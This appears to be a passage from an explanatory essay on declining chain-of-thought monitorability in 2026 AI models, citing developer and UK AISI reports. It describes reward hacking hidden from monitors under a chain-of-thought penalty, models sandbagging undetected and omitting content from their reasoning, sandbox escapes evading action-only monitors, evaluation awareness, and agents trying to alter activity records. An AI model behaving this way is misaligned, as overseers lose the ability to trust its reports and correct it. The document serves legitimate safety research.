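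The table combines these figures for a model that starts with 100 shortcuts, on the assumption that the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the signs of them did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, shortcuts the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The model's use of related terms fell much more, which suggests that it also described the shortcuts it still mentioned more briefly or in milder words. Someone who judged the model by how often it used suspicious language would have concluded that the penalty was working well.

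In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly level. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in discussion, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. Google could detect the problem only because it could compare the reasoning with signs of shortcuts in the solutions. It cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their chains of thought.

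### The decline in 2026

That autumn, both developers and outside testers reported that models had become harder to monitor. When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it wrote there. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

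That finding adds to the difficulty with safety tests, because better elicitation may not be enough if a model can underperform on purpose without leaving signs of it. OpenAI told Astra to underperform, so the result shows that the model can do this but not that it usually does.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is reassuring about long plans that are harmful throughout, but less so about long, legitimate tasks with a short harmful part.

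OpenAI also reports that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Some of that drop could reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour, at least for flags that depend on the chain of thought. OpenAI also has evidence of improvement from tests of whether the model respects security boundaries. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, was "deeply worried" by the decline and thought that monitoring chains of thought had no good substitute.

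UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. It concluded that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. In December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* with a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The institute found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

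*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra, without written steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no data on how often models do this in normal use.

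Another experiment tested whether a monitor with access only to a model's actions would detect the model escaping a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the model can reach. In the simulation with the weakest protections, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the rate over all runs was about 16%. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

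Because this monitor never read the model's reasoning, the experiment gives an idea of how much protection would remain if that reasoning became uninformative and overseers had to rely on actions. It isn't evidence that reading chains of thought has stopped working.

A model's awareness that it is being tested may also affect the results. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. We know this only because the models wrote it down. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

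The decline has not been steady from one model to the next. According to Cheng, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet. GPT-3's ability to reason in steps had also gone unmeasured, but a model's control over its chain of thought weakens a safety check.

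### Whether the technique has helped safety

The best case for chain of thought assumes that developers would have built models capable of long reasoning anyway, either with much larger models that answer directly or with designs that reason in internal states. A model that writes its reasoning in English is much easier to oversee than an equally capable model of either kind. Written reasoning has also helped in practice. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to 凤凰网, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

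Critics can answer that chain-of-thought prompting, by leading to reasoning models, probably also produced much of the ability that now needs oversight. Developers will keep that ability, but the readable reasoning that came with it is already becoming less informative. Readable chains may also have made developers complacent, since a company that can read its model's reasoning has less reason to invest in other checks and may treat a chain with no signs of misbehaviour as proof of good behaviour. Korbak and colleagues warned against this false security. OpenAI is now looking for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, after the chains have already started to become less informative.

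These arguments compare chain of thought with different alternatives. Written reasoning seems clearly better than hidden reasoning at the same level of ability, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't change that. Whether it is better than slower progress is much less certain. That depends on how much sooner the technique brought powerful models, and on how well researchers have used the years in which they could read models' reasoning. Nobody has measured either, though the growth in ability since 2024 makes the downside of faster progress look larger than it did when Christiano and Conjecture argued about it.

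Developers can still prolong the benefit by keeping penalties off the chain of thought, as Google now does, and by declining to adopt designs that reason without text. The experts whom Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will take over, and many thought that training models to be easy to oversee could become a central part of safety work. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to give up some performance while its competitors don't. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want every developer to publish the opaque depth of its models, so that outsiders can at least see when a developer makes a large change.
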